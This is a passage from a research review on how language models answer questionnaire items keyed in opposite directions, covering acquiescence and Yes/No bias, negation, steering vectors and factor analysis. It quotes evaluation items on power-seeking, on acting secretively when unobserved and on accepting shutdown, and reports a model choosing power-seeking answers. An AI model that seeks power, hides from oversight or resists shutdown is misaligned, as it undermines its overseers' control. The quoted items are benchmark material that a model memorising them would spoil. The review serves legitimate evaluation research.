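| All forward-keyed | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| All reversed by opposites | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| All reversed, half opposites and half negated | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

In the original version, the one-factor model fits badly and the two groups of items correlate at only 0.56. In the other three versions, the correlation is between 0.96 and 0.99. The topics are nearly the same in all four versions, so most of the split must come from mixing the two directions, and reversed statements alone do not produce it.

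A tendency to agree and truthful answers from people in the middle of the trait each produce a split between forward and reversed items only when a scale mixes the two, so the better fit of the one-directional versions does not mean that people answered them more accurately. Cronbach's alpha rose from 0.88 in the original version to 0.95 in the all-forward version, but some of that rise may come from consistent bias.

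In the original version, the second factor seems to follow reversal rather than negation. On this method factor for reverse-keyed items, the three negated items have an average loading of 0.56 and the six opposites 0.54, though three negated items are very few.

The last version tests the type of reversal more directly, because all its items have the same key. A method factor for the negated items barely improves the fit, and only one of its nine loadings is above 0.31. A method factor for the opposites raises the CFI from 0.86 to 0.92. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the type of reversal may have an effect of its own, though probably not a strong one.

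The content of the statements may explain even this result. The two largest loadings on the factor for opposites, 0.62 and 0.53, belong to statements about enjoying tasks with known solutions and liking tasks that need little thought once learned. The other seven range from −0.20 to 0.34, which is odd for a factor attributed to shared wording. Zhang and colleagues note that someone can like both simple and complex tasks, so the factor may reflect a liking for easy work, which is different from a dislike of thinking. In an exploratory two-factor analysis, only 11 of the 18 statements loaded most strongly on the factor predicted by a split between opposites and negations.

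Negation damaged at least one item. The last version contains a clumsy statement that begins "I would not rather do something that is sure to challenge". It loaded at 0.40 in the one-factor model, compared with 0.81 when the researchers reversed the same item with an opposite.

### What researchers ask language models to write

Human questionnaires vary widely in how they reverse statements. Zhang and colleagues say that most reversed items in psychological measures are negated, but only a third of the reversed items in their own scale are. Meyer and colleagues found an explicit negation in only 1 of the 30 items of the Barratt scale, a measure of impulsiveness. Language models may not reverse statements the way human authors do, and the mix of negated and other reversals may differ between models and prompts.

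*Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (Lim, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example of a request for reversed items. The researchers had four language models write items for personality traits, values and character strengths, with half the items written in favor of each trait and half against it. The prompt contains the trait's name and definition, along with instructions to avoid the name, begin each item with a given subject such as "I", and make the items distinct. Its last line requires all items to be "positively" or "negatively" correlated with the trait. The prompt does not mention negation or opposites. The researchers ran it separately for each direction, so they knew the intended key of every item.

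It also leaves open what a low score means. Lim and colleagues explain that a high score on a negative item indicates a low level of a trait such as achievement, but a high level of the opposite trait when there is one, as with extraversion and introversion. For example, agreeing with "I do not care about winning" would indicate a low level of achievement, while agreeing with "I prefer to spend my evenings alone" would indicate a high level of introversion. A model gets the same instruction in both cases and can write either a contradictory or a contrary statement.

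To simulate respondents with a low level of a trait, the researchers wrote the reversal themselves, replacing "I highly value" with "I oppose". These phrases are contraries, since someone who is indifferent to conscientiousness neither values it highly nor opposes it.

Lim and colleagues then used an embedding model to represent the meaning of each generated item as a list of numbers, grouped similar items, and kept the one nearest the centre of each group. This step might change the proportion of negated items. *Discovering Semantic Structures in Psychological Scales* (2026) warns that embedding models may treat words like "not" and "never" as important features of a sentence, and so separate items that measure the same trait in opposite directions.

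To avoid this, that study used a language model to turn reverse-keyed personality items into forward-keyed ones. The prompt specifies minimal changes, natural wording and no double negatives. The smallest change is to delete "not" from an item that already contains it, or to add "not" to an item without a negation, such as "I make a mess of things". Adding "not" produces a forward-keyed negated item, so the instruction to change little favours negation, at least for items that don't already contain one.

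Other prompts do not request reversed items, including the two that Brooks (2026) used in *What Reaches Expert Review?* to have two language models write 32,000 personality items. Both prompts name or describe characteristics at one end of each trait, such as "anxious" and "insecure" for neuroticism. One advises against words such as "always" and "never" unless they are necessary.

The models could still have written some reversed items. The first prompt requires only that items be "related to" the characteristics, and "I rarely worry" is related to being anxious. The required output contains the characteristic and the statement but no scoring key, so it would not identify such an item as reversed. A researcher who simply added up the answers would score that item in the wrong direction.

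Brooks's software flagged negation and reverse wording for later review. It flagged an average of about 16 items in each 40-item questionnaire it assembled. Those flags also covered statements that combine two ideas, strongly evaluative language, and sentences that are not proper self-descriptions, so 16 is only a rough upper limit for negated and reversed items combined.

Advice for practitioners is no more specific. AIR (2025), an American research organisation, recommends that prompts define the trait, give the answer scale and state how many reverse-coded items to write. A developer who follows this advice controls how many items are reversed, but not how the model reverses them.

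A prompt can ask for a particular kind of reversal. The prompt in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) has a model write pairs of instructions, the first to make another model show a trait and the second to make it suppress the trait. The second instruction must tell the model both to avoid the trait and to show the opposing behaviour, such as avoiding rudeness and being polite when the trait is "impolite". These are instructions, not test statements, but the same distinction between avoiding a trait and showing its opposite would work in a prompt for test items.

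Nobody appears to have published a count of how many of language models' reversed items contain a negation. Producing one would not be difficult, since Lim et al. and Brooks have both released their generated items.

### Reversals in the Model-Written Evaluations

The persona sets in the Model-Written Evaluations are also public, and papers that use them print a few items. One is the statement quoted earlier about clearly communicating one's motives, which is reverse-keyed but contains no negation. Tan and colleagues print another, "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved", from a set on whether a model believes that humans are not watching it. This item is forward-keyed because the matching answer is "Yes".

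The trait in this set contains a negation. The simplest forward-keyed statement would be "Humans are not watching me", and the simplest reverse-keyed one "Humans are watching me", so "not" could be more common among the forward-keyed items. A researcher who pooled many persona sets and took "reverse-keyed" to mean "negated" would put these items in the wrong group.

Other sets in the collection offer a choice between two written answers. In a power-seeking item that Tan and colleagues reproduce, an AI system can gain influence over life-and-death medical decisions. The system welcomes the role in one answer, while the other begins "I do not think I should be entrusted with that much power" but then states a preference for an advisory role. Because both directions appear within one item, it has no forward or reverse key in the usual sense. A preference for or against negated sentences could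 still affect the choice.

Tan and colleagues also wrote pairs of instructions to strengthen or weaken the behaviour in each set. In 35 of the 39 pairs they list, the weakening instruction adds "not", as in "You do not want to acquire more power". The exceptions include "low in openness" and "untruthfully". Some of the pairs with "not" are still contraries. One contrasts being "very interested" in music with being "not interested", which leaves out people with a mild interest. These instructions are not test items either, but they show how readily people use "not" when they need many reversals quickly.

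One pair seems to be the wrong way round. For a set on the belief that AI systems are not an existential threat to humanity, the instruction meant to strengthen the belief says that they very likely are one. The negation in the set's name probably caused the mistake.

Errors of this kind also occur in the labels of the test items. In 2024, researchers examined 16 of the sets on risks from advanced AI and found that the power-seeking and wealth-seeking sets had inverted answer keys. They also found that Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku chose the answers labelled power-seeking on 88% of the model-written questions but only 25% of human-written ones. If the key was still inverted in that comparison, the correct figure for the model-written questions was 12%. Some answer options also contained a note on whether they showed the behaviour, so a model could respond to the note instead of the content.

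Inverting the key of a whole set reverses the score but keeps the items in the same groups. Wrong labels on individual items harm a study of wording more, because they mix forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in the groups the researcher wants to compare. Before analysing answers, a researcher would have to check each item's key and record separately whether the item contains a negation.

### When every reversal is a negation

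If a language model writes statements like "I would accept being switched off" and reverses all of them by adding "not", words like "accept" stay the same, so w is always +1 and k equals n. The reverse-keyed items are then the only negated ones, and all of them are negated.

Now take two respondents on a five-point scale. Respondent A has a trait level of 3.5 and agrees half a point too much with every statement. Respondent B has a trait level of 4 and no general tendency to agree, but the word "not" raises B's answers by one point. Without noise, and assuming that "resist" is the exact opposite of "accept", they give these answers:

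| Statement | Respondent A | Respondent B |
|---|---|---|
| I would accept being switched off. | 4 | 4 |
| I would not accept being switched off. | 3 | 3 |
| I would resist being switched off. | 3 | 2 |
| I would not resist being switched off. | 4 | 5 |

The set contains only the first two kinds of statement, and A and B answer them identically. After recoding, both score 3.5, which is correct for A and half a point too low for B.

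The same ambiguity affects a factor analysis of many respondents. A respondent with trait level θ and a general bias of b toward agreeing would give the same answers as one with trait level θ + b and an extra shift of 2b on negated items. The correlations are therefore the same whether respondents differ in how readily they agree or in how they react to "not". A factor model can distinguish these explanations only with an added assumption, for example that the trait and the effect of "not" are unrelated. More statements of the same two kinds would not help, because A and B differ only on the statements with "resist", which the set leaves out.

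## How language models answer statements keyed in opposite directions

Questionnaires written for people reverse many statements without a negation, so models' answers to them can show how strongly the models lean towards agreement when "not" is absent. Meyer and colleagues collected the broadest set of such answers by giving their 56 models two test batteries. One is the 300-item IPIP-NEO, which measures the Big Five traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The other consists of 24 instruments on risk-taking, including both questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between gambles. The human comparison data came from 20,993 people who had already taken the first battery and 1,507 who had taken the second.

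The models received each item in a new conversation, at temperature zero, with an instruction to reply only with one of the permitted answers. Of the 56 models, 46 have open weights and between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The other ten are proprietary and include three Claude models, three GPT-5.4 models and Grok 4.2. These ten answered the personality questionnaire in April 2026 and the risk battery in May.

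### Comparing the two halves of a questionnaire

Meyer and colleagues test for bias with the raw answers, before any recoding. For each respondent, they average the answers to the forward-keyed items of a trait, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, and separately the answers to the reverse-keyed items, such as "I keep my cool". Under their equation for a single answer, the expected averages are

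forward mean = θ + b

reverse mean = 2m − θ + b

where θ is the trait, b the response bias and m the midpoint of the scale. Because the trait moves the two means in opposite directions and bias moves them together, their covariance across respondents is

Cov(forward, reverse) = σ_b² − σ_θ²

with σ_b² and σ_θ² as the variances of bias and trait. The two means correlate negatively if respondents differ mostly in the trait and positively if they differ mostly in bias.

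| Trait | People | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

The correlation is negative for people and positive for models on all five traits, even without the five models that gave the same answer to every item. If the correlation is ρ, bias makes up (1 + ρ)/2 of the combined variance of trait and bias. Bias therefore accounts for 9–16% of that variance among people and 81–90% among models.

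These shares are relative, so a high one can mean that models are very biased or that their traits hardly differ. Suppose bias has a standard deviation of 0.2 points in two groups, while the trait has a standard deviation of 0.6 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Bias then makes up 10% of the variance in the first group and 80% in the second, although it varies equally in both. Small trait differences would be unsurprising because developers train most assistants towards a similar character, and the models do cluster near the middle of every trait.

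Both causes seem to contribute, because the models are also more biased in absolute terms. Averaged over the instruments with both kinds of item, Meyer and colleagues' measure of bias is 0.09 for the average person, 0.23 for the proprietary models and 0.48 for the open ones. The human figure is low partly because averaging thousands of people cancels some of their individual biases. The typical proprietary model is about as biased as individual people are on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion.

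The test also assumes that respondents attend to the direction of the items. A model that ignores direction, as careless people do, agrees with both halves to the degree that matches its trait level. If such models differed in the trait, their means on both halves would rise and fall together, and the formula would count this as bias. The positive correlations therefore show that models' answers do not reverse when the items do, but they do not show why.

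Total scores can still be useful when bias is high. The neuroticism scale has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, so by the earlier score formula only a tenth of the bias enters the total. The paper's title calls psychological profiles "largely a measurement artifact". That is a fair description of scores from one-directional scales, but bias distorts totals from a nearly balanced scale much less, provided it is equally strong on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The models' traits may still differ too little for these totals to measure.

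### Consistency without a trait

On a one-directional scale, bias can pass for excellent measurement. Imagine ten items that measure nothing, answered by models that differ only in how readily they agree, so that any two items with the same key correlate at 0.6. After recoding, items with opposite keys correlate at −0.6. The results depend entirely on how many of the ten are reversed:

| Reverse-keyed items | Mean correlation between items | Cronbach's alpha |
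|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| 5 | −0.07 | −1.67 |

The scale looks highly reliable when it has no reversed items. When five items are reversed, the mean correlation between items is slightly below zero, because 25 pairs of items have opposite keys and only 20 have the same key.

Meyer and colleagues' data look much like this. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers had a mean inter-item correlation of 0.61 and alphas between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the mean correlation was about zero and alpha fell as low as −0.52. Across all 29 instruments (five on the Big Five and 24 on risk), the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the mean inter-item correlation.

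Reversed items were not assigned to the instruments at random, so the balanced instruments might differ from the others in some other way. But people answered the same instruments, and for them the correlation was only −0.41. Their answers were less consistent than the models' on one-directional instruments and more consistent on balanced ones, which is hard to explain by a difference in item quality. The models' correlation was also between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions the researchers tested. The conditions varied in whether a model could see the earlier items, whether its answer was read from generated text or from the probabilities of the possible answers, and whether the answer options came in the usual order.

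Reversing the answer scale for every item doesn't help, since the bias still pushes all the answers the same way. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing it for half the items, which would avoid the need to write reversed statements, but nobody has tested this. It should work if models lean towards a number or a position on the scale, but not if they lean towards agreeing, because they would still favour "agree" when it moved to the other end and the bias would stay in the score.

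### Larger models and opposite leanings

Bias declines only weakly with model size. Among the 46 open models, the correlation between absolute bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranges from −0.14 to −0.25 across the five traits, and none of these correlations is statistically significant. With this many models, a correlation must reach about 0.29 in magnitude to be significant, so a modest decline is quite possible. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones on every measure, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism, but there were only ten proprietary models.

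Sühr and colleagues had described an "agree bias", but Meyer and colleagues found that the direction of the bias differs between models, with some leaning towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. They argue that this speaks against sycophancy, the tendency of trained assistants to tell users what they want to hear, as the explanation, because sycophancy should make all models lean towards agreement. A tendency to give flattering answers would not explain the bias either. A model that presents itself as agreeable and calm accepts flattering statements and rejects unflattering ones, which raises its trait score but not its bias. The bias is also not random, since a model's bias on one questionnaire resembles its bias on another, although the resemblance is weaker between questionnaires and behavioural tasks.

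These opposite leanings affect a factor analysis more than a shared leaning would, because only differences between respondents can separate the halves of a questionnaire.

How researchers collect the answers can also change the bias. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had models answer a workplace survey in the role of real employees, and collected answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in two ways. The model agreed more than the employees did by 0.53 human standard deviations when it wrote its answers as text, and by 1.48 when it returned a probability for each point on the scale. The format may not be the only cause, because the two set-ups also differed in the language of the prompt and in how the model sampled its answers, and the researchers could not confirm that both used the same model. Still, it would be unwise to treat a measured bias as a fixed property of a model.

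Meyer and colleagues note further limits. They tested each model without assigning it a character and included no models from before the final stage of training. Their equation leaves out other answering habits, such as preferring extreme answers or the midpoint. Many of the items, such as "I like to go to parties", assume the respondent has a body, and models might differ more clearly on traits that suit them better. The study covers personality and risk, so its figures may not hold for statements about shutdown or honesty. Many of the 56 models also come from the same few families, so the sample is effectively smaller than 56.

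### "Yes", "No" and agreement

Most model-written items ask for Yes or No instead of a number. A model that leans towards "Yes" on such a test could be favouring that word, whichever option comes first, or affirming what the question proposes. Huang (2026) separated these three biases in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, which tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations that differ mainly in how much the model reasons before answering. Huang gave the models moral dilemmas and asked in some prompts whether they approved of an action and in others whether they opposed it, with either Yes or No printed first. Further prompts replaced Yes and No with neutral labels such as A and B and switched which label stood for which answer.

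Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest apparent bias, −0.91 on a scale from −1 (always "No") to +1 (always "Yes"). It usually answered "No" both when asked whether it approved and when asked whether it opposed. The word "No" itself accounted for −0.70 of this bias, and the order in which the answer options were printed accounted for −0.21.

Sonnet 4.5 more likely rejected both statements because of the word "No" than because it was undecided. An undecided model could truthfully reject both, but it would also do so when the labels are A and B. With those neutral labels, Sonnet 4.5 had almost no lean towards either verdict (+0.04).

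GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had the opposite profile. Its apparent bias was only −0.08, so a test that only compared "approve" with "oppose" would have passed it. But with neutral labels it leaned towards the affirmative verdict by +0.42, the most of any configuration. A lean towards affirming and a lean towards the word "No" may have cancelled out in the Yes/No version. Claude Sonnet 5 also leaned towards affirming, by about +0.3. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its highest reasoning setting, but with reasoning off its answers were biased by word, position and label. All 23 configurations had at least one bias distinguishable from zero, and the newest models were not consistently better.

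On a Yes/No disposition test, b would include all of these biases, so they could produce a factor that contrasts the two keys even if no statement contained the word "not".

Huang also measured the models' views with ratings, averaged over 24 versions that varied the scale, its direction and the wording. These ratings ranked the dilemmas consistently, and the models mostly agreed on the ranking. This agreement fits the small trait differences in Meyer and colleagues' data. A model can hold a stable view of each dilemma even though most of its differences from other models come from bias.

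In an earlier study, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Daniel Braun reported a general lean towards "No". Braun gave five models classification questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause is valid or void. In the neutral prompt, he asked them to choose between the two options, A and B. In the other prompts, he asked whether A was true, whether the model agreed with A ("Do you agree that this clause is valid?"), whether it didn't agree, and whether it disagreed. The table gives the percentage of answers to the English questions that amount to choosing B, calculated from the published counts.

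| Model | Neutral choice | "Is it A?" ("No") | "Do you agree?" ("No") | "Don't you agree?" ("No") | "Do you disagree?" ("Yes") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 41 | 33 | 25 | 59 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20 | 62 | 58 | 51 | 78 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12 | 29 | 25 | 20 | 53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48 | 63 | 62 | 58 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 63 | 58 | 53 | 57 |

Braun concluded that models lean towards "No" in English whether it means agreement or disagreement. The first three question forms fit this conclusion, but the last, "Do you disagree?", does not. In every form, Braun compared the number of "No" answers with the number of times the model chose B in the neutral prompt, but in the last form "No" means A. Llama 3.1 8B gave 1,390 such answers, which is 190% more than its 479 neutral choices of B but less than half of its 2,915 neutral choices of A. All five models shifted towards B, whichever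 word expressed it. Perhaps the neutral prompt inflated the number of A choices by naming A first.

The "agree" and "disagree" questions can be compared without the neutral prompt. A consistent model answers "Yes" to exactly one of the two, so half of its answers should be "Yes". GPT-4o answers "Yes" 49% of the time, but the four open models do so between 60% and 65% of the time. On the Polish questions, all five models answer "Yes" more than half the time, while on the German ones the direction of the imbalance varies.

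Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, also found no common direction. They asked 29 models 14,320 Yes/No questions about inferences with words like "probably" and "might", for example whether someone who will probably be at the party might be there. Most models had a fixed preference for one answer, "Yes" for some and "No" for others. To expose this, the researchers scored each model by the lower of its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and its accuracy on those whose correct answer is "No", so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Only nine of the 29 did better than chance. The preference also appeared in questions without negation.

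### Whether "not" has an effect of its own

All of this bias could exist even if models handled "not" perfectly. Meyer and colleagues tested whether negation caused their result by dropping the reverse-keyed personality items that contain a negation. The correlations between the forward and reverse means changed by −0.03 to +0.08 and all stayed clearly positive, so negation did not produce them.

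But the check would easily miss a separate effect of negation. Suppose the trait has a variance of 0.2 and the bias a variance of 0.8, which gives a correlation of 0.6. Suppose also that a quarter of the reverse-keyed items contain "not", and that models' reactions to it have a variance of 0.4. Averaging all the reverse-keyed items shrinks each model's reaction to a quarter of its size, which adds only a sixteenth of 0.4, or 0.025, to the variance of the mean. The correlation drops from 0.600 to 0.593. Dropping the negated items would therefore change it by less than 0.01, even though they share a substantial factor. Researchers would have to look at the correlations among the negated items to find it.

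Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, directly compared reversals that use negation with other reversals, though not for self-descriptions. They gave three small open models (Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B) a claim, a starting probability and the probabilities reported by several peers, and asked how likely the claim was. They then asked about the opposite claim, subtracting each probability from 1, so that 0.25 became 0.75. The two answers should add up to 1. On 2,304 requests taken from a simulation of agents influencing one another, Qwen's answers added up to 1.18 on average. In the earlier equation, this is a bias of 0.09 towards "true" on a scale from 0 to 1.

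A second experiment used 24 invented situations with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. In half of the comparisons, the opposite of "the token is red" was "the token is blue", and in the other half it was "the token is not red". Both reversals mean the same thing here because the token must be red or blue, whereas in a questionnaire an antonym rarely means the same as a negation. Even without a negation, all three models were two to ten times as inconsistent as when the researchers paraphrased a claim. Using "not" made Qwen and Llama more inconsistent but Gemma less so.

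A wording factor would require the effect of "not" to differ in direction between models, and each model to react to "not" in much the same way on most items. Three models are far too few to establish one, and the effects varied from situation to situation. For example, when the prompt stated which outcome had occurred, "not" changed Qwen's consistency a lot in a few situations, raising it in some and lowering it in others.

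Imel and Qi also tried averaging each answer with the reversed answer to the opposite claim, as a balanced scale does. After five rounds in which models received one another's answers, Llama's mean squared error was 0.071 with the original claims and 0.345 with their opposites. Averaging gave an error of 0.153, which is lower than the mean of the two but about twice the error with the original wording alone. The result was similar for Qwen, but for Gemma averaging gave a lower error than either wording alone. When one wording produces much more error than the other, averaging carries some of that error into the result.

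The form of the negation also affects accuracy. Hasan and colleagues asked some questions in the form "Is it incorrect that …?" and others in the form "Is it not correct that …?". The two are logically equivalent, but accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points. In ordinary English, the second form often invites the answer "Yes", as in "Is it not a lovely day?". This may also explain why all five models in Daniel Braun's study gave 4 to 8 percentage points fewer "No" answers to "Don't you agree?" than to "Do you agree?". Both studies put the negation in the question, however, whereas a test item such as "I would not accept being switched off" has it in the statement, where it does not suggest an answer.

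### Negated facts and negated self-descriptions

Models make many more mistakes when a negation changes which facts are correct answers. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions about facts, images and logic puzzles. For example, any city except Madrid would be a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" When models had answered the original question correctly, they repeated that answer, such as "Madrid", for 37% to 71% of the negated questions, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

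The researchers altered the internal activations of four open models to trace how negation works when it succeeds. The word "not" weakens the retrieval of the original answer and strengthens other answers of the same type, such as "Paris". Negation fails when this effect is too weak to overcome the original answer, and models repeated that answer more often when they had been more confident in it. A model may also tend towards one replacement answer, and it is especially likely to repeat the original answer when the two are the same.

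If models ignored "not" this often in statements about themselves, disposition scores would be much less accurate. Suppose two models are equally willing to accept shutdown, at 4.5 on a five-point scale, but one overlooks "not" in 30% of the negated statements and the other in 70%. Their average answers to those statements would be 2.4 and 3.6 instead of 1.5. On a scale with equal numbers of plain and negated statements, their scores after reverse-scoring would be 4.05 and 3.45. Differences this large between models would also produce a wording factor.

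There are good reasons to doubt that the failures carry over at this rate. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question, so a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake, which is less likely with an ordinary sentence such as "I would not accept being switched off." The factual question also requires the model to produce a replacement from many candidates, while a Yes/No item has only one other answer, printed in the prompt. Finally, the negation in a factual question has to overcome an answer the model has learned from many texts, whereas many self-descriptions may have no such answer.

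The last reason is weaker for the dispositions that matter most. Developers train models extensively on how to talk about oversight and honesty, so a model may be as confident that it would accept shutdown as it is that Madrid is the capital of Spain. If confidence has the same effect on statements about dispositions, negated items would fail most often for the dispositions trained most heavily. Yoon and colleagues did not test statements about the model itself, so this is a guess.

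### Keying and steering on model-written items

None of these studies used model-written disposition items, but Tan and colleagues did in their work on steering vectors. They tested two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, on 40 datasets, most of them from the Model-Written Evaluations. They added each behaviour's vector to the model's activations at strengths from −1.5 to +1.5 and measured how steeply the preference for the matching answer rose with strength, which they call "steerability".

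On the persona sets, the slope depended on whether an item was forward-keyed, with "Yes" as the matching answer, or reverse-keyed, with "No" as the matching answer. The answer word and its A or B label together explained much of the variation between items in some sets and very little in others. "Yes" items were usually easier to steer, though not in every set. The researchers had balanced the answers, so an excess of "Yes" items cannot be the reason. In several sets, steering moved almost half of the items in the wrong direction.

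The same amount of steering changes answers more on one half of the test than on the other. A bias towards "Yes" would instead make the model say "Yes" too often at every steering strength, leaving the slope unchanged. If we treat a steering vector as an artificial change in the trait, the slope is comparable to a loading, so forward-keyed items would usually have higher loadings than reverse-keyed ones. Unequal loadings don't require a second factor, just as people's independent mistakes on negated items don't. But they do mean that the reverse-keyed half is a weaker measure of the behaviour, at least in these two models, which are now old.

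The cause could be the answer word, the direction of the statement or a negation inside it. It may lie partly in the items, since datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

Joschka Braun (not the researcher who studied legal questions) followed up this work in a thesis on 36 of the datasets, using the same Llama model. For each item, Braun compared the activations after the matching and non-matching answers. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions across a dataset, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. Changing the prompts used to build the vector changed its direction but had little effect on how well it worked. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly describes how the model represents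 the behaviour. In some of these datasets, then, the items may not all draw on the same internal representation. The thesis does not compare forward-keyed with reverse-keyed items, or negated with non-negated items, so the differences could come from the content of the statements as easily as from their wording.

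## Factor analyses with language models as respondents

Factor analysis starts from a table with one row per respondent and one column per item. In a human survey each row is a person, but with language models a row can be a separate model, a character that one model plays, or a repeated run of the same model on the same prompt. This choice determines which differences the analysis can detect, and therefore what a wording factor would mean.

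### Models, characters and repeated runs

Sühr and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary slightly, or a population in which each answer comes from a new member. Earlier researchers had assumed one or the other. For a factor analysis, this distinction matters less than why the rows of data differ.

| Rows | What varies between rows | What a wording factor would mean |
|---|---|---|
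| Different models | Training, size, developer | Some models react to the wording differently from others |
| Characters played by one model | The description of the character | The model reacts to the wording differently in some roles |
| Runs of one model, a new conversation for each item | Chance | None should appear |
| Runs of one model, all items in one conversation | Chance and the answers already given | Later answers follow earlier ones |

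Repeated runs of one model contribute nothing to a factor analysis if each item is asked in a new conversation. The model's answers to items 1 and 2 in "run 7" are linked only by the run number the researcher assigned. The two answers vary randomly and independently, so they do not correlate across runs, and no number of runs would yield a factor.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė saw the effect of such independence in their October 2026 audit, which used the workplace survey described earlier. Fourteen of the models were "decision models", which return a probability for every point of the rating scale instead of text. For all 14, the correlations between items were less similar to the human ones when the researchers drew each answer at random from these probabilities than when they used the rounded average. For seven models, the similarity fell by more than half.

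Pooling runs is misleading because runs of the same model are not independent respondents. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had each of 25 models answer every item 30 times, which gives 750 rows. A correlation between two items has to reach about 0.07 to be statistically significant with 750 independent respondents, but about 0.40 with 25. Contreras therefore weighted the rows so that each model counted once, and repeated the analysis on each model's average answers.

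Averaging also reduces noise. Suppose two items correlate at 0.6 across models, and chance adds as much variance to each answer as the differences between models do. The correlation is then only 0.3 across the 750 rows, but about 0.58 across the 25 averages.

Characters produce real correlations, but from a different source than models do. An answer by one of a model's characters, counted from the midpoint of the scale, can be written as

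x = k(θ + t) + b + d + ε

Here θ and b are the model's own trait level and response bias, and t and d are the character's departures from them. As before, k is the key and ε is noise. Across the characters of one model, θ and b are constant, so only t and d can produce correlations. Models that answer as themselves have no t or d, so correlations across them can come only from θ and b. One analysis therefore can't replace the other, because they share no source of variation except noise.

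A wording factor found across characters can be absent across models. A model might play some characters as people who agree with everything or misread "not", yet do neither when it answers as itself. Characters may also cover the whole range of a trait, including the middle, where truthful answers can create a curved second factor. If developers have trained all the models to accept shutdown, none of them falls in the middle, and that factor disappears.

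A model may react to "not" the same way whichever character it plays. That reaction contributes to a factor only if the sample includes other models that react differently.

### Opposite-keyed items across characters

Sühr and colleagues first measured bias without characters. They gave a 50-item personality questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. Their "agree bias" is the average recoded answer to the forward-keyed items minus the average recoded answer to the reverse-keyed ones, which is 2b in the earlier equation.

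The average person had an agree bias close to zero. GPT-4's was 0.6 points, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each had a bias of 1.5. Since b is half the bias, these correspond to b values of 0.3 and 0.75. A model with a trait level of 3.5 and a b of 0.75 answers 4.25 to forward-keyed items and 3.25 to reverse-keyed ones, so on average it agrees with both. Fewer than one person in 200 had a bias as large as GPT-3.5's or Llama 2's, while GPT-4's was larger than 89% of people's.

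For the factor analysis, the researchers switched to the BFI-2, a 60-item inventory of the Big Five traits. They collected 100 completed questionnaires from each model in each of three settings. In the first two, the model played 100 characters, seeing one item per conversation in one setting and all 60 items in one conversation in the other. In the third, the model played no character, and the researchers fixed its answer to the first item and had it answer the other 59 in the same conversation.

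They then ran a principal components analysis on the answers before recoding. In human data, the items for each trait load on their own component, and forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items have opposite signs. No model reproduced the five components in any setting. GPT-4 separated the signs to a limited degree when it played characters and less when it did not. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did not separate them when they played characters and answered one item per conversation.

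The earlier formula for the covariance of the two halves predicts loadings with the same sign when respondents differ more in bias than in the trait. But this may be due to the characters as much as to the models. One character is described as a vegan who practises yoga daily, meditates a lot and works in marketing, which gives little indication of how anxious or talkative they are. If the descriptions barely change the trait, even modest differences in bias will determine the signs. The same models might have produced opposite signs if the characters had been described as shy or outgoing.

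A confirmatory model with an acquiescence factor could have separated the bias from the traits. The BFI-2's developers had used one, and it improved the fit for people to an acceptable or nearly acceptable level. For the language models, the software found no solution in any setting. The language models may still have had such a factor, since estimation can fail for several reasons. For example, a bias that is large but nearly the same for every character leaves almost no variance to estimate.

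The reliability figures are also hard to interpret. With all the items in one conversation, Llama 2's answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94, higher than the 0.87 for people, but a one-factor model had a CFI of only 0.49. Half of the BFI-2's items are reverse-keyed, so if a model's answers to both halves rise and fall together, recoding should push alpha towards zero or below. An alpha of 0.94 would make sense if the software had flipped items according to their loadings instead of their keys, because that makes any set of correlated items look consistent.

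A one-factor model fit GPT-4's answers about as well as it fit people's, with a CFI of 0.78 when GPT-4 received all the items together and 0.79 for people. All three language models date from 2023, so the size of their biases is weak evidence about current models, but the problems of choosing characters and checking signs remain.

### Five factors across 25 models

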